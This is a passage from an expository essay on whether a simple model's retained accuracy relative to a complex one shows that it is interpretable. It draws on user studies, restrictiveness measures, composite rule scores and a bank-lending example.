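Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019) carried out such a check in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They showed 1,000 people, recruited online, a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with only three units in its middle layer. Participants worked out each model's answer for a set of numbers, then said what it would be if one number changed slightly. A defence lawyer might need both skills, to check a client's risk score and to see whether it would have differed for someone of another race.

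The models learned from artificial data with two, four or eight inputs, and all were at least 99% accurate on the test data. Any one model's retained performance relative to another was therefore between 0.99 and 1.01. People's success with the models varied much more. The table covers the 930 participants who passed a simple addition test and said they had done their best.

| Model | Worked out the answer | Predicted the answer after a change | Did both |
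|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The tree was clearly the easiest to work out, but over a third of participants still failed at least one task with it. Logistic regression, which researchers usually consider readable, was not significantly easier to work out than the neural network.

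The result depends on how the researchers presented the models. For the logistic regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet that took them through every multiplication and addition. A person can complete it without learning which inputs matter, so the first task is a weak test of understanding. The inputs were also just letters, and a loan officer might do better with familiar inputs such as income and debt.

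*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what people do with a model's predictions. In a series of randomised experiments, 3,800 participants saw functionally identical models that differed only in the number of inputs and in whether people could see the inner workings. The performance ratio between any two of these models is 1, so it does not reflect either difference.

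As expected, people who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out its predictions, but they were no better at following the model when it was right to do so. Seeing the model's inner workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The home-loan tree makes 23 more mistakes per thousand applications than XGBoost. If officers review every decision, they have to correct at least 24 more of the tree's mistakes than of XGBoost's for the tree to lead to better decisions. The bank can't assume they will just because they can read the tree.

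In *It's Just Not That Simple*, a study of machine learning for public policy, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but they also didn't find that interpretable models were easier to explain. So listing a model's type as readable is not enough to show that its users will understand it better.

### Several meanings of "interpretable"

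In these experiments, being able to work out a model's answer did not help people spot its mistakes, and "interpretability" could refer to either ability. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued in 2018 that the word does not refer to a single concept. As Räz reports, Lipton distinguishes simulatability, the ability to compute a model's output for a given input, from decomposability, the property that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning. A linear formula with 500 inputs is decomposable, because each coefficient gives the effect of one input, but its output would be tedious to calculate by hand.

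Räz argues that people also understand linear formulas and trees in different ways. In a linear formula, an extra $1,000 of income changes the prediction by the same amount for every applicant, so someone who learns the effect for one applicant knows it for all. With a tree, people can't infer what happens in one leaf from what happens in another. The tree's advantage is that a few yes-or-no questions describe exactly which applicants each leaf contains.

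He identifies four properties that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, more parts, more complicated curves, and more interaction between inputs. These properties are hard to combine into one scale. If researchers rated models by interaction alone, because nobody can plot the joint effect of five inputs, they would reject a small tree that splits on five inputs in turn. An additive model with very irregular curves is simpler than that tree in its interactions but more complicated in its curves.

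Lipton concludes that interpretability is ill-defined. Räz disagrees and compares interpretability to mathematical proof. Different theorems need different methods, yet mathematicians can say clearly whether a particular proof works. In the same way, researchers can say what a reader learns from a particular tree or formula, even if they can't score both on the same scale.

This is a convincing defence of the concept, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a single number. Two studies may both report that "interpretable models" retain 97% of a reference model's accuracy, but if one means models that people can calculate by hand and the other means models whose parts people can plot, the two figures measure the accuracy retained under different requirements.

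Räz also distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world. A loan officer can perfectly understand a model that always predicts repayment and learn nothing from it about who repays. Predictive performance matters for understanding the world, because a model that predicts badly is a poor guide to borrowers. But good predictions don't guarantee this understanding, since an input can predict default without causing it.

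### Easy, noisy and selected data

A ratio near 1 may reflect the task more than the model, because very easy data and very noisy data both produce ratios close to 1. Measuring retention above the baseline corrects for noise. No formula corrects for easy data, but a bank with an easy task doesn't need one, because the simple model is a good replacement there. That result may not hold on a harder task.

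Even within one task, the result depends on which cases researchers test. Liang describes an experiment on a model of how people play unfamiliar games. The model assumes that people choose the best action against an opponent who plays at random, and it predicted existing experimental data very well. Liang and Drew Fudenberg then trained an algorithm to recognise games in which the model would fail, generated new games of that kind, and had people play them. The model predicted people's choices in these games poorly, although the choices followed consistent patterns that another model explained better.

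The new games were chosen to be difficult, so the model's performance on them isn't typical either. But its high score on the earlier games did not indicate that it would fail on these.

### Flexible models and restrictiveness

Economists pair completeness with restrictiveness because a flexible model can score high on almost any data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* measures restrictiveness by testing the model on invented data.

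The researcher first decides which patterns are conceivable, such as valuations that rise with the size of a prize. A computer draws many patterns at random from this set and fits the model to each one as closely as possible. For each pattern, the researcher calculates

discrepancy = model's smallest possible error / baseline's error

Restrictiveness is the model's average discrepancy on random data. It is 0 if the model can fit every possible pattern exactly and 1 if it never improves on the baseline. On real data, the discrepancy equals 1 minus completeness, so restrictiveness is 1 minus the model's average completeness on random data.

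Suppose a bank divides applicants into three equal groups with low, middle and high incomes. The model fits a straight line to the groups' default rates, and the baseline predicts the average rate for everyone. If the rates are 80%, 30% and 10%, the best line predicts 75%, 40% and 5%. Its squared errors total 150, compared with 2,600 for the baseline, so the discrepancy is 0.06. If the rates are 20%, 80% and 20%, the best line is flat and makes the same predictions as the baseline, so the discrepancy is 1.

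If each rate is equally likely to take any value, the average discrepancy is exactly 0.5. If the researcher allows only patterns in which default becomes less common as income rises, the average drops to 0.09, because a straight line comes close to most such patterns. The same model therefore looks fairly restrictive or very flexible, depending on which patterns the researcher counts as conceivable.

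The paper applies the measure to a version of prospect theory with one parameter for the value of money and two for how people misjudge probabilities. The data are valuations of 25 lotteries without losses. For comparison, the researchers generated 100 sets of random valuations that lie between each lottery's two prizes and rise when the lottery improves.

| Parameters the model can adjust | Completeness, real data | Restrictiveness | Average completeness, random data | Difference in completeness |
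|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Value of money and one for probability | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Both for probability | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Value of money only | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The full version has the highest completeness, but it also captures 71% of the possible improvement on random valuations, so much of its success could come from flexibility. The version with only the two probability parameters has a completeness 0.04 lower but fits random data much less well, which makes its success better evidence about how people judge lotteries. The version with only the value of money, a form of expected utility theory, fits real people's valuations no better than random ones.

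Counting parameters would not have revealed this. The two middle versions have two parameters each but differ in both measures. In the paper's second application, to games, one model assumes that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. It was very restrictive, but an alternative with the same number of parameters was even more restrictive and also predicted real choices better.

An older measure by the economist Reinhard Selten is the share of conceivable patterns that a model can fit exactly. It ignores near misses. Liang compares a model that requires one outcome to be higher than another with a model that allows a scattered half of all combinations. Both fit half of the patterns exactly, but the second can come close to any pattern and so rules out very little. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* points out that the share is usually zero for formulas with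 a few parameters, so Selten's measure would rate them all as maximally restrictive.

Restrictiveness also has a weakness, because it depends on how the random data are chosen. Prospect theory's restrictiveness rose only from 0.29 to 0.35 when the random valuations no longer had to rise as a lottery improved. But it ranged from 0.17 to 0.41 when the researchers slightly changed the random distribution in 100 different ways. They consider the finding robust because the average was 0.30, but the range is wide enough to matter when two models have similar values. Restrictiveness also varies with the type of problem, and was 0.50 for lotteries with three possible prizes.

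The measure also depends on everything a formula could fit, but economists who use prospect theory already have a good idea of its usual parameter values. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* takes parameter values from earlier research instead of fitting them to the new data. Prospect theory then keeps 66% of the completeness it has when fitted, and expected utility theory keeps 85%. Disappointment aversion, which assumes that people give extra weight to disappointing outcomes, keeps only 3%, so nearly all of its apparent success came from fitting. With the usual values, prospect theory is about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete. A bank can't easily do the same for a decision tree, because no earlier research has established the income at which the tree should split.

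Measuring restrictiveness addresses the objection about flexibility but not the one about readability. A tree with a separate leaf for each of the 25 lotteries could match any valuations exactly, so its restrictiveness would be 0, but a patient reader could still follow it. A trained neural network with fixed weights is extremely restrictive because it allows only one pattern of predictions. It may also be nearly complete, but nobody can read it.

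### Equal scores, different mistakes

Two models with the same score can make mistakes on different people. For example, XGBoost and a decision tree could each classify 800 of 1,000 applicants correctly but misclassify different applicants.

| Applicants | Number | XGBoost correct | Tree correct | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 800 | 640 (80%) | 680 (85%) | 1.06 |
| Self-employed | 200 | 160 (80%) | 120 (60%) | 0.75 |
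| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) | 1.00 |

The tree doubles the number of mistakes for self-employed applicants from 40 to 80, even though it appears to lose no performance overall. A short tree could easily have this fault because it has only a few splits, and training favours splits that improve predictions for the most people.

The bank should calculate the ratio separately for each group, but this works only for groups that it thinks to check and that are large enough. In a group of 50 applicants, if exactly one of the two models is right for 12% of them, the margin of error on the accuracy gap is about 10 percentage points. Even if the two models were equally accurate in every group, they could disagree about many individual applicants.

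A readable model has an advantage here that the ratio does not measure. An officer who reads the tree may notice that it contains no question about how an applicant earns a living, and suspect a problem before the bank has enough data on the self-employed to measure one.

### Composite scores and frontiers

One proposed repair is to add other qualities to performance. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, define an interpretability score for models made of if-then rules:

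score = a × predictivity + b × stability + c × simplicity

The weights a, b and c add up to 1. When the outcome is numerical, predictivity is R². For stability, the researchers split the training data in half, build a model from each half, and calculate the proportion of rules that the two models share. Simplicity compares the total number of conditions in a model's rules with the total for the simplest model in the comparison, which scores 1.

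Margot and Luta tested five methods on six data sets with numerical outcomes and gave each quality a weight of one third. The table shows their results for predicting computer performance. The last column shows the score if predictivity has a weight of one half and the other two qualities have one quarter each.

| Method | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Score, equal weights | Score, half on predictivity |
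|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tree | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| RuleFit | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| NodeHarvest | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Covering Algorithm | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| SIRUS | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

SIRUS comes first when the weights are equal, even though it predicts worst, but falls to the bottom, about level with RuleFit, when predictivity gets half the weight. SIRUS also had the lowest predictivity and the highest score in predicting the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish. RuleFit predicted best on five of the six data sets and had the lowest score on all six.

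An algorithm that ignored the data could score well. If it always returned the same one-condition rule and predicted no better than the average outcome, its predictivity would be 0 and its stability and simplicity would both be 1. Its score would then be 0.67, higher than any of the five methods achieved on the computer data. The robustness measure γ has a similar fault, because random guessing counts as perfectly robust.

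Margot and Luta acknowledge several other problems. A hundred rules with one condition each and one rule with a hundred conditions count as equally simple. Two rules that pick out the same cases in different words count as different, which lowers stability. The score has no meaning for a single model, because simplicity is relative to the other models in the comparison. Margot and Luta also did not test whether people found the high-scoring models easier to understand. The three parts of the score are useful to report, especially stability, because an officer who has learned one tree won't want a completely different one after next month's update. But adding the parts together hides the trade-off the bank has to make between them.

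Plotting each model's performance against its simplicity leaves that choice visible. The researcher then marks the frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both. For the computer data, the frontier contains RuleFit, the regression tree and the Covering Algorithm. SIRUS wins under equal weights but is not on the frontier, because the Covering Algorithm is both simpler and more accurate.

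The plot rules out fewer methods as researchers add qualities. If stability also counts, all five methods are on the frontier, because none is at least as good as another on all three qualities. A bank would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a more stable model, and it couldn't get the answer from a formula. A plot of completeness against restrictiveness works the same way. Such plots also don't solve the problem of readability, because the number of conditions is only a guess at how hard a model is to understand.

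### Testing users directly

The most direct remedy is to measure what people can do with the model and report the result beside the performance ratio. δ-interpretability already allows the target model to be a person, and the observer argument for it is a good reason to test people's performance instead of asking whether they feel they understand.

A test of interpretability should match the reader's purpose. A lawyer who wants to challenge a decision needs to know what would have changed it, and an officer who reviews decisions needs to recognise when the model is wrong. The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues show why a bank can't test one of these tasks in place of the other. A second group should do the same task with the complex model, so that the bank can tell how much of the first group's success is due to the simpler model's readability.

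Such tests need many participants. In the experiment with the worksheets, 64% of people completed both tasks with the tree and 46% with logistic regression. If a separate group of 50 people had used each model, the margin of error on that 18-point difference would have been about 19 points. The results also apply only to similar users, tasks and presentations, so a bank would have to repeat the test after a major change to its model.

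An easier substitute may be to count the operations a computer performs to reach an answer, as Friedler and colleagues did. This gives trees and formulas a common unit. In one tree, an answer five levels down took 17 operations and an answer ten levels down took 32. People took longer as the number of operations rose. They also made more mistakes with trees, but their accuracy showed no clear trend with logistic regression or the neural network. The count is therefore a reasonable way to compare two trees, but it has not yet been tested as a way to compare a tree with a formula.

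### When the ratio becomes a target

These weaknesses matter more when someone has a reason to exploit them. Suppose a regulator lets a bank describe its lending model as interpretable if a tree retains 95% of XGBoost's accuracy. The bank could meet the target by raising the tree's depth limit, choosing a weak reference model, or testing on applicants whose outcomes are easy to predict.

A simple model can also have complex inputs. If the bank gave the tree XGBoost's own risk score as an input, one split would reproduce all of XGBoost's answers. The tree would have two leaves and a retained performance of 1.00, but the officers would know no more than before about why an applicant was refused. A less extreme version happens in practice. According to Räz, Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of complex models, and that this processing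 can make them harder to interpret.

Organisations can also have an incentive to report a low ratio. Rudin proposes that they report how accurate interpretable methods are before they introduce a black box. Under this proposal, a bank that prefers its black box has a reason to put little effort into the tree, because a low ratio would justify the choice it has already made.

A regulator can limit both kinds of manipulation by having someone without a stake in the result set up the comparison and keeping the test data secret. The regulator should also require a test with the people who will use the model. The two-leaf tree would pass any check of its size or accuracy, but it would not help an officer predict how a change in an applicant's debt would affect the decision.
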